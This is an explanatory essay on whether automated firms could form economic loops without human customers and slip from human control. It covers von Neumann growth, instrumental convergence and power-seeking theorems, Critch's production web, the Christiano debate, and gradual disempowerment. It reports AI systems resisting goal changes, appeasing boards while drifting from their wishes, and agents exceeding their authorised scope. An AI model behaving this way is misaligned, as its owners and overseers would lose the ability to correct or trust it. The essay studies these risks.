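Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he calls obviously speculative, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Everyone involved wants something besides profit. The inventor hopes to improve humanity, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who drives her child to soccer practice.

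The company then loses these people one by one:

1. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and software replaces the chief executive.
2. An investment fund run by software buys the company from its human shareholders.
3. The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other firms, so the mother is no longer a customer.
4. The same happens everywhere, until software-run banks lend to software-run companies that supply other software-run companies.

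Such an economy could open mines, build railways and even reach other planets, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless".

The third step needs a different explanation from the first, because a firm saves money by dismissing a worker but gains nothing by losing a customer. The company would stop selling batteries to the mother only if truck operators paid more for them or if she could no longer afford them.

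Alexander's simplest loop has two firms. One uses mining robots to produce steel, and the other uses steel to produce mining robots. Each accepts either money or the other's product, so they could keep trading and growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. He admits that the real economy is far more complicated and that he does not know whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

### The loop in numbers

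Suppose a robot produces 15 tonnes of steel a year, building a new robot takes 10 tonnes, and a tenth of the robots wear out each year. In a year, 100 robots produce 1,500 tonnes. If the firms use all of it to build robots, they add 150 and lose 10, so they end the year with 240.

If people consume a share c of the steel, the growth rate is:

growth = 1.5(1 − c) − 0.1

This is the formula sA − δ from the basic model of full automation, where A is 1.5, the saving rate s is 1 − c, and depreciation δ is 0.1.

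| Share of steel that people consume | Annual growth | Robots after five years | Steel for people in year one | Steel for people in year six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140% | 7,963 | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Half | 65% | 1,223 | 750 tonnes | 9,172 tonnes |
| About 93% | 0% | 100 | 1,400 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes |

Human customers therefore slow the loop down. They could also keep buying and still become unimportant. If people took a fixed 750 tonnes every year, their share of the steel would fall from 50% in the first year to 7% in the fourth, and growth would approach 140%.

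A real loop would need much more than steel. If the robots also needed chips that only outsiders could make, the firms would have to sell steel to those outsiders to pay for them. The loop is closed only if its members can make every input, including electricity and spare parts. Even then, it could not grow at 140% for long. At that rate, after 16 years it would produce about 1.8 billion tonnes of steel a year, roughly as much as the world does now, and shortages of ore, energy or land would slow its growth.

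### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann described an entire economy in which goods are used to make one another. He presented the model at Princeton in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). Workers' food counts as an input, like fuel, and owners reinvest all income above these necessities. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* compares the workers in this model to draft animals.

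Von Neumann proved that there is a state in which every industry grows at the same rate, and that this rate equals the interest rate. Zalai (2003), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, explains that it is also the highest rate at which all industries can grow together.

The steel loop shows why the two rates are equal. A robot is worth 10 tonnes of steel. After a year, its owner has 15 tonnes of new steel and nine tenths of a robot, worth another 9 tonnes. Together they are worth 24 tonnes, so the return is 140%. If the owner reinvests everything, the stock of robots also grows by 140%.

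Now suppose each robot needs a minder. A human minder consumes goods that take 3 tonnes of steel a year to make, and software that does the same job uses 1 tonne. Steel firms with human minders earn 110% a year, and those with software earn 130%. The interest rate in von Neumann's equilibrium is then 130%, so a firm that borrowed to employ people would lose money, and no firm would employ them. Removing human consumption from the inputs raises the economy's maximum growth rate.

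Michio Morishima added owners' consumption to the model in 1960, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption*. In the steel loop without minders, if people consume half the steel, the return on a robot is still 140%, but the number of robots grows by only 65% a year because people consume the rest of the return.

Von Neumann's model therefore supports the claim that an economy can grow without human customers, and even that it grows fastest that way. But the model assumes unlimited land and other natural resources. It also assumes that owners reinvest, so it cannot explain why they would. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, quoted by Zalai, thought von Neumann's paper showed that "not very good economics" could produce a contribution of great importance.

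### Machines that make machines

Economists were already arguing about whether an economy can grow without human customers in the 1890s, when the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that production creates its own market, as long as industries grow in the right proportions. When a machine replaces a worker, bakers lose sales, but total sales stay the same if the owner spends the saved wages on fuel and more machines.

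In *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, Bukharin (1925) quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme case, in which machines replace every worker except one. That worker runs all the machines, which make more machines and whatever the owners want to consume. If the owners consume less, the economy uses more of its coal and iron to produce coal and iron, until the minerals run out.

Bukharin replied that machines are normally a stage in making consumer goods. New machinery for textile mills eventually produces more cloth, which somebody has to buy. He also argued that producing more fuel would require more workers, who would buy more goods. Neither argument applies to the steel loop under full automation, because it needs no extra workers and never produces consumer goods. Bukharin said that a loop that really produced coal and iron only to make more of them would have no more economic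 importance than ordering the last worker to spit at the ceiling all day. This is a reason to think the loop useless, but it does not show that the loop would stop.

Rosa Luxemburg made a stronger objection in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), where she asked for whose sake owners would keep expanding production. She argued that it could not be for their own consumption, because they do not consume what they reinvest, nor was it to feed their workers. She called building machines to build more machines a "merry-go-round in thin air". She also complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had shown only that his sums worked on paper, not that owners would behave that way. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, interprets her theory as one about too little investment rather than too little consumption.

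Luxemburg concluded that capitalism could grow only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants and people in countries that were not yet capitalist. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki thought that she and Tugan-Baranovsky had both made serious mistakes. In *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovski and Rosa Luxemburg* (1967), he agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that firms exist to make a profit, so producing coal and steel makes as much sense to them as producing bread if it is profitable. Each owner invests if he expects to sell what he makes, and owners do not meet to decide whether investment has a purpose for their class as a whole.

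But Tugan-Baranovsky had assumed that what could happen would happen. Kalecki imagined an economy whose capital grows by 4% a year after replacing the 3% that wears out. With $1,000 of capital, owners must invest $70 a year to sustain this growth. As long as they do, everything sells and they have no reason to stop. If they become more cautious and invest only $60, machine makers lose a seventh of their sales, so they dismiss workers. Those workers buy less, and owners' profits and consumption fall too. Because some equipment is now idle, owners then invest even less. The economy may never return to 4% growth, because nothing in its structure requires it to grow.

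Kalecki thought that innovation could keep investment going. Owners expect the latest machines to give them an advantage over rivals with older ones, so they invest even if the market as a whole is not growing. This motive could be strong in an automated economy if AI sped up invention, though Kalecki warned that innovation might not create enough demand to keep all equipment in use.

Governments can also be customers. Kalecki agreed with Luxemburg that arms orders could absorb goods nobody else would buy, provided the state paid for them by borrowing or by taxing profits. If it taxed workers instead, they would have less to spend, and the new sales would only replace old ones. By the same logic, a state that bought military robots could support a large steel industry even if there were few consumers, although people might still decide what the state bought.

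Kalecki's problem could also arise in the steel loop. If the steel firm expects weak sales and orders 120 robots instead of 150, the robot maker needs 300 fewer tonnes of steel. With no human customers, that steel remains unsold, and the firm may order even fewer robots next year. The firm would avoid this problem if its software followed a fixed rule to exchange all its steel for robots, but somebody would first have to choose that rule.

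### Who would pay for a loop that never pays anyone?

Alexander gives two reasons to doubt that closed loops would form. The first is that the earliest firms must have sold to people, because there were no other customers. Later firms sold to those firms, and so on, which means every firm should ultimately serve somebody's wants. A rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but would have little reason to. The second is that people ultimately own the companies. If a fund owns a company and another fund owns that fund, the chain should still end with the people who put in the first money, though he is not certain of this.

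The value of the loop's shares depends on whether it ever pays its owners. Suppose investors put in 100 robots and could earn the same 140% a year elsewhere. If the loop reinvests everything for five years and then hands over its robots, they receive 7,963, which are worth 100 robots today when discounted at 140% a year. The result is the same if they wait ten years or fifty, so investors could always have a good reason to wait another year. But if the loop never pays, the shares are worth nothing to somebody who keeps them.

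Shareholders who can order a payout or sell the robots own something valuable even if they have not yet received anything. If they have lost that power, their shares have value only while they can find another buyer. The mine would still work even then. Investors' money paid for the first robots, but the loop makes later ones with its own steel. Someone therefore needs a motive to start the loop, but it can continue as long as nobody stops it. Whether people could lose the power to stop such firms is a separate problem.

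### Would the loop collapse like a bubble?

Closed loops, in which an industry mainly supplies itself, might collapse as financial bubbles do. As long as AI systems are tools with no wants of their own, people are the only source of demand. Software that runs a steelworks, for example, has no use for steel. The industry then depends on investors who expect it to find real customers later, and they will stop funding its expansion when they no longer expect this.

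This is plausible for a loop that relies on outside money. Suppose the steel firm buys 150 robots a year, and savers lend it the money for 100 of them because they expect car makers to need the steel eventually. If the savers lose confidence, orders fall to 50 robots, and the robot maker loses two thirds of its sales. A loop that pays for everything out of its own production doesn't depend on lenders, so all its robots could keep working even if its shares became worthless.

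The economy also would not need billions of consumers. If a few owners received nearly all the income, firms could make rockets and palaces instead of cars and bread. Firms could also borrow what the owners saved, within the limits on borrowing that apply during the transition. But this does not show that an economy can do without customers altogether, because owners who had everything they wanted would have no reason to expand production further unless they competed for status or power.

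### Loops that nobody intended

Alexander thinks a loop could still form by accident. Small mismatches could add up across a hundred layers of firms between a mine and the people it ultimately serves. If each layer devotes 99% of its work to what the next one needs and wastes the rest, only 37% of the mine's work serves people. He gives a real example of activity with no obvious human purpose: proposals to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny delays in financial signals. Somebody still expected to profit from those platforms, so they are an example of waste more than of a closed loop.

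He also describes two pricing algorithms that accidentally raised the asking price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. This shows that automated firms can react to each other in ways nobody planned. But the algorithms could raise the asking price without selling or producing anything. A steel loop would have to keep its mines and factories working, which is much harder to do by accident.

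People could also create a non-human customer on purpose. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. If it held 0.1% of all wealth, he argues, the other 99.9% would still serve people. That is true at first, but if the charity's wealth grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 4%, it would own half of all wealth after about 123 years.

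## Does competition make every firm seek resources, whatever its owners want?

Suppose one owner of Tarn Batteries wants cheap bicycles, another wants to fund hospitals, and a third wants a bigger fortune. All three might want Tarn to buy the lithium deposit beside its plant, because the lithium would earn money that helps with each aim. Tarn's software could work this out and buy the deposit, but whether it would depends on how AI agents reason. Market competition could also leave firms like Tarn owning most of the lithium without any such reasoning, if firms that happened to buy mines grew and the others shrank.

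### Why agents with different goals might want the same things

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would help agents achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

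*Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, explains that an agent can seek resources without wanting them for their own sake, just as a traveller can buy a plane ticket without enjoying buying tickets. The thesis also has exceptions, such as an agent with a small, limited task and an instruction to change as little as possible, which would gather only what the task required.

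A firm also has little reason to seek a useful resource if it can reach the same goal more cheaply. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but the traveller has no reason to buy it if another seller charges $400. Similarly, owning a mine would help Tarn make batteries, but buying lithium from someone else's mine might be cheaper.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of part of the thesis. Their model has a finite number of states, such as "plant running" and "plant closed". The agent's actions move it from state to state, sometimes partly by chance, and a reward function scores each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a plan that earns the most reward possible.

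They define the power of a state as the best score an agent can get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the higher score, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

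Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favour by taking a set of scores and counting the ways to assign them to the states. Suppose Tarn's software can either shut down for good or keep running and settle in one of three other states. Four different scores can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest score in only six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to keep running, although none of these reward functions assigns a score to survival itself. Turner and colleagues find the same in the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive because a living player can still reach thousands of end states.

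The theorem needs several assumptions:

- **The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one.** Otherwise the numbers of options cannot simply be compared.
- **The agent must care about the future.** The shutdown result is for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. In the main example, an agent that cares only about its next step has no tendency to keep its options open.
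- **The agent must be optimal, and the world must be finite and fully visible to it.** *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the first of these conditions and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would take resources from others. They say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so counting all possible reward functions equally does not give the probability that a real system will seek power.

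### Gallow's objection and the replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by hoarding resources.

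He then considers Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Sia can care about how she gets a result as well as the result itself. For example, she might want to calculate digits of π and not want to stop for anything else. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is buying a mine.

When Sia has more options or makes several decisions in a row, Gallow does find that she tends to choose acts with more predictable results, keep her desires unchanged, and leave herself more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival.

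An option that leads to more choices later can still make survival less likely. Suppose an agent called Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so desires picked at random tend to favour it, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing her.

The assumption that desires are random is the easiest to challenge. Gallow accepts this in a reply to critics, but asks what probabilities they would use instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that his result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals. People would know something about the goals of Tarn's software, because its owners would probably train it to make money. Resources are more useful for making money than for an average random goal, so Gallow's result gives little reassurance about commercial AI.

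Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that knowing this often doesn't let us predict what an agent will choose. If Tarn can buy either a mine or a patent, which one gives it more power may depend on what it wants to do. Predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since it could then achieve almost anything, but a firm with many equal rivals is far from that position.

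An agent that seeks power may also stop before it does serious harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that AI would disempower humanity requires showing that many agents would want power enough to accept that result.

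Thorstad doubts that training mistakes would produce such extreme goals. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests started collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it would not. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do when it could act. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests in 2026, but those tests don't show how markets would behave.

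### How a market can favour firms that gather resources

Under market selection, firms that earn and reinvest more grow and the rest shrink, whatever anyone intends. The economist Armen Alchian illustrated this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though the travellers had no plan.

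Firms that make a profit survive, whether they planned well, copied someone else or were lucky. In Alchian's account, a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest possible one. A badly run firm can therefore survive if its rivals are no better.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a firm that makes decisions by habit or even at random will prosper and be able to expand if its decisions happen to match those of a firm that maximises profit. Other firms will lose resources unless somebody keeps giving them more. Friedman concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit. Koopmans replied that if selection is the reason for this assumption, economists should model selection itself.

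In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that Friedman was right that selection favours firms that maximise profit, as long as firms can grow only by reinvesting what they earn. If firms can also raise money from investors, this may no longer hold, because growth then also depends on where investors put their money. Even when the most profitable firms win, the economy may not become efficient.

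In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley studied competition among investors. If investors can trade against every risk and total output stays within limits, the investors who survive in the long run are those with the highest value of:

ln β − D

Here β measures patience, as the weight an investor gives to consumption next year compared with this year. D measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Suppose a new machine has a 50% chance of working each year:

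| Investor | Believed chance | β | ln β | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Ben | 60% | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |

Ben's beliefs about the machine are less accurate than Ann's, but he is more patient, so he saves more and eventually owns nearly everything. If they were equally patient, Ann would end up owning nearly everything. When investors cannot trade against every risk, people with false beliefs can sometimes do so even without being more patient.

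These results support the idea that markets favour owners who reinvest, but not the idea that markets always favour the best decisions. Selection also works only if firms differ and keep their differences long enough. A human chief executive may reverse a predecessor's policy, whereas software could apply the same policy in every new plant for decades. Selection could therefore be stronger among automated firms, although somebody would have to create a firm that never pays anyone before selection could favour it.

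### What it costs a firm to serve people

Suppose four firms start with $100 million of capital each and earn a return r of 30% a year, compounded continuously. A firm that pays out a share p of its income grows at a rate of r(1 − p). After t years, its size relative to a firm that pays out nothing is:

relative size = e^(−rpt)

It therefore takes ln 2 ÷ (rp) years to fall to half the size of the other firm. If it pays out 1% of its income, this takes 0.693 ÷ (0.3 × 0.01) = 231 years.

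| Share of income paid out | Annual growth rate | Capital after 20 years | Total paid out by then | Time to fall to half the relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | $40.3 billion | $0 | Never |
| 1% | 29.7% | $38.0 billion | $0.4 billion | 231 years |
| 10% | 27% | $22.1 billion | $2.4 billion | 23 years |
| 50% | 15% | $2.0 billion | $1.9 billion | 4.6 years |

A payout of 1% hardly matters on any ordinary business timescale, but one of 10% matters within a generation. The firm that pays out 10% also gives its owners more in total over 20 years than the one that pays out 50%, so patient owners may choose fast growth even without pressure from rivals.

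These payouts slow growth only if people spend them on consumption. If shareholders use their dividends to buy new shares in Tarn, Tarn can grow as fast as if it had kept the money.

A higher return makes the gap open sooner, but the amount of growth needed stays the same. By the time the firm that reinvests everything is twice the size of the firm that pays out 10%, it has doubled ten times and is about 1,000 times its original size. With a payout of 1%, it would have to double 100 times, to about 10³⁰ times its original size.

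Physical limits would stop growth long before that. Earth receives about 20,000 times as much solar energy as people use now, according to *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with a researcher who studies what advanced AI could do to the economy. If the firm that pays out nothing grows 20,000-fold and then stops, a firm that pays out 1% would by then be 91% as large, one that pays out 10% would be 37% as large, and one that pays out half would be less than 1% as large.

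Shulman has also argued that serving human ends need not slow growth much, because people can wait until later to pursue those ends. He compares two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to create happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second and create happy lives once there is little left to claim. Until then, its only burden is storing the instructions for what to do later, which he estimates might slow it by a trillionth. It can also check copies of those instructions for errors, so its goal need not change along the way. Because only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, such a small disadvantage has no time to become large.

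Tarn could similarly reinvest everything for 20 years and pay dividends afterwards, but people need food in the meantime. It could instead pay out a fixed sum each year. As in the steel loop, this slows growth less over time than paying out a fixed share. Suppose Tarn starts with an income of $30 million a year and pays out $15 million every year. After ten years, it is 52% as large as a rival that pays out nothing. Its relative size then approaches 50% without falling below it.

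Being half as large as a rival would not necessarily ruin Tarn. The difference in size would matter more if the rival could use its size to buy the only lithium deposit or win political favours. Shulman's argument also depends on the owners still being able to collect what the firm saved for them. If other people seize the firm, or the owners lose control of its software, they could lose everything by waiting.

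Keeping people in charge could cost a firm more than paying them, because people make decisions slowly. If requiring human approval cut Tarn's return from 30% to 20%, Tarn would fall to half its rival's size in seven years, even if it paid out nothing. So the claim that serving human ends costs too little to matter is convincing for small or delayed payments, but not for close human supervision. Competition could push owners to give up supervision, which is one of the concerns behind Critch's production web.

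### How firms differ from the agents in the thesis

A firm's owners can change its goal. If Tarn's shareholders want hospitals instead of growth, they can elect a new board to replace or retrain the software. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that an agent would try to prevent this, because an agent whose goal is changed is less likely to achieve the original one. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Either way, the owners' legal right to change the goal helps only if the software carries out the change.

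Courts can also make a firm pay dividends. In 1919, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Ford to pay its shareholders about $19 million. Henry Ford had decided to keep most of the profits to expand the company and lower car prices. But the court let the expansion go ahead, and courts usually leave such decisions to the board.

A takeover can stop a firm from gathering resources it uses badly. Suppose Tarn puts $100 million into projects that earn 2% a year, while its shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere. That $2 million a year is worth only $20 million to them. A buyer could pay $50 million for Tarn, sell its assets for up to $100 million and keep the difference. But if Tarn's projects earn 30%, its shares are more valuable because it reinvests, so a buyer would have no reason to stop it.

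Bankruptcy limits expansion too. Suppose a firm stakes all its capital each year on a project that has an equal chance of multiplying it by 2.5 or losing it all. The firm's expected gain is 25% a year, but it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten years. A careful firm that earns 5% a year would outlast almost all such firms. When a firm fails, its creditors can sell its factories to someone with different aims, who may keep them running.

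Finally, governments can make all firms serve people at the same time. A firm that pays out more than its rivals falls behind. But if every firm pays 10% of its income in tax, they all grow at 27% instead of 30%, and their relative sizes stay the same. The problem returns if some firms can escape the tax by moving abroad.

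## Could competing automated firms slip from human control without anyone intending it?

Tarn's owners could lose control of the company even if nobody tried to take it from them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this might happen across a whole economy in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

### The production web

Critch's story has five steps:

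1. **Management software spreads.** Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflow and communications and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and some firms replace even their chief executives.
2. **Slower firms lose.** Automated firms negotiate and deliver faster, so firms that keep human managers fall behind and have to automate too.
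3. **Automated firms trade with one another.** Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing come to supply everything the others need. One of them builds engineering software that can upgrade the management software. Nearly all the human workers leave, with generous retirement packages.
4. **Regulators fall behind.** Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. People still get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Board members no longer know whether the firms serve people or merely appease them.
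5. **The firms use up what people need.** By the time people agree that the firms are dangerous, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended plants. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, because the machines can do without them.

Alexander's ascended economy loses its human customers along the way, but the production web sells to people almost until the end.

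*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives the second step some formal support. In its model, firms that combine people and machines can reduce their human share gradually. But if every firm is either all human or all machine, progress in AI can wipe out the human firms suddenly. For example, if human firms make a charger for $10, machine firms that make it for $10.10 win no customers, but at $9.90 they could win all of them. A government might then have little time to react. However, the model only covers who produces, and a machine firm could still do what its owners want.

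### Why the order of events may not matter

Critch calls the production web a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Keeping one person away from the restaurant may even be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

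He retells the story with different details. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate rather than lose the firms' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. Governments could then shut down the web of automated firms only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

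Competitive pressure drives every version of the scenario. If a government shut down one firm, or made its software safer, another firm could take its place. Critch therefore recommends both giving each AI system strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the pressure on all firms at once. In *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, he and Stuart Russell classify a similar case as "diffusion of responsibility", because many separate creators build the technology and no one is uniquely accountable for the harm.

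However, Critch wrote all the versions, so their shared ending doesn't show that a real economy would end the same way. The walkers would change their plans if they saw the restaurant was on fire. The process is robust only if no opposing pressure is as strong as competition.

### Would an aligned firm turn against its owners?

An AI system is aligned with someone if it does what that person wants. In the discussion below Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as possible. He asked when such a firm would start using its resources against its shareholders. Competition might explain why firms produce and save a lot, but it does not determine what they eventually do with the proceeds.

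Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not warn the board. If machines could still secure electricity for factories, he could not see why aligned machines would fail to secure food and oxygen for their owners.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, Tarn's software might meet the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to hold fewer. The software warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to agree on a limit, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

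Suppose Tarn and its only rival each earn $100 million a year while their boards review major decisions. A firm that drops its reviews makes mistakes that cost it $10 million, but it takes $30 million of profit from a slower rival. Tarn's profit is then:

| | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn keeps reviews | $100 million | $70 million |
| Tarn drops reviews | $120 million | $90 million |

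Tarn earns $20 million more without reviews, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop them and end up $10 million worse off than if both had kept them. As with layoffs in the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a promise to keep the reviews would not last unless someone could enforce it.

Christiano was not persuaded, because he sees software that keeps the board content while drifting from what the board really wants as a central example of misalignment. Someone who takes your property and returns it only if you check every day is not working for you. He concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned. In the table, for instance, unsupervised software costs each firm $10 million but still earns the owners $90 million, which is far from a catastrophe.

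Small errors need not compound, because an aligned system would try to correct its earlier mistakes and the board could still step in occasionally. Critch's point about degrees of alignment can make these errors look more serious. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the board wanted and the losses multiplied, only 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions.

Critch then offered another explanation, in which a group that cares only about power might build more productive firms within a society that wants to preserve human values. Rival societies would copy those firms or invest in them to keep up, and the power-seeking parts of each society would cooperate until they overwhelmed the rest. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese competitors would lose sales. He argued that competition should favour firms that keep such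 methods to themselves or charge for them.

Carl Shulman argued that a few governments, including those of the United States and China, are strong enough to force a slowdown. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and aligned AI advisers would warn them of the danger. But he thought competition is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. This narrows the disagreement between the two sides, since failed bargaining can lead people to accept misaligned systems they would otherwise reject.

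The steps depend on different failures:

| Step | What has to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Firms automate management | Nothing; owners may gain |
| Boards drop their reviews | Boards fail to agree on a limit |
| Automated firms trade mostly with one another | Nothing; owners may still receive the profits |
| Countries loosen their rules | Governments fail to agree on a common standard |
| Firms refuse to pay or obey their owners | Systems are misaligned, or owners lose their legal rights |
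| Firms destroy shared resources such as clean air | Failed bargaining can be enough, because each firm bears only part of the damage |

The last row is the strongest argument that aligned firms could cause a disaster. Suppose Tarn could save $1 million by dumping solvent into a river. This would do $5 million of damage to the town, but Tarn's shareholders would bear only $100,000 of it. Software that served only those shareholders would dump the solvent. If a hundred firms did the same, all their owners could be worse off. But this would lead to extinction only if it continued after the owners and governments could see that it was killing them.

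In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century. In *My Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech* (2024), he gave roughly even odds of extinction through gradual automation, most likely after a loss of control between 2030 and 2040. These are personal judgements, and the exchange with Christiano gives little support for such a high figure unless the systems are also misaligned.

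### When firms and governments no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%.

People influence the economy deliberately by boycotting companies, going on strike and voting for regulation. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible but more important influence, because firms and governments can't function without them. Full automation would remove that influence and weaken the deliberate kind too. For example, people couldn't put pressure on a firm by going on strike if no firm employed them.

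The same could happen to governments. Suppose a school programme costs $10 million and raises pupils' later wages enough to bring in $12 million in tax. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for it. If machines did all the work, the programme would bring in nothing, and that government would rather spend the money on power plants. Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders, whereas automated forces might obey any order.

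Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison. It argues for a tax on the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models process, and recommends passing it before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens receive free public healthcare but cannot vote in national elections, so this is better evidence that people can lose influence without becoming poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

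Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and other basic goods, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, as in Barnett's argument.

One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If the state taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state needs them less than before. The firms can also use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as people and institutions follow their ordinary incentives.

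### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If machines do earn wages, competition among them could keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

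He also points out that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and since they deal with one another repeatedly, they could punish anyone who broke an agreement. He cannot see why they would compete until they lost everything.

Kulveit replied that the people at the top may have less control than their titles suggest. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. AI systems in government might likewise serve the institution and leave its human leaders to approve whatever the systems propose. Property rights would not solve this, because the state has to enforce them.

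Another participant in the discussion objected that British kings did not lose their power smoothly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. That history looks more like an open struggle for power than a gradual drift, though it does show that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

Owning capital may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had great wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answers that people could have AI systems invest for them, as they use professional investors today. That would protect people who already own capital, provided the systems were aligned.

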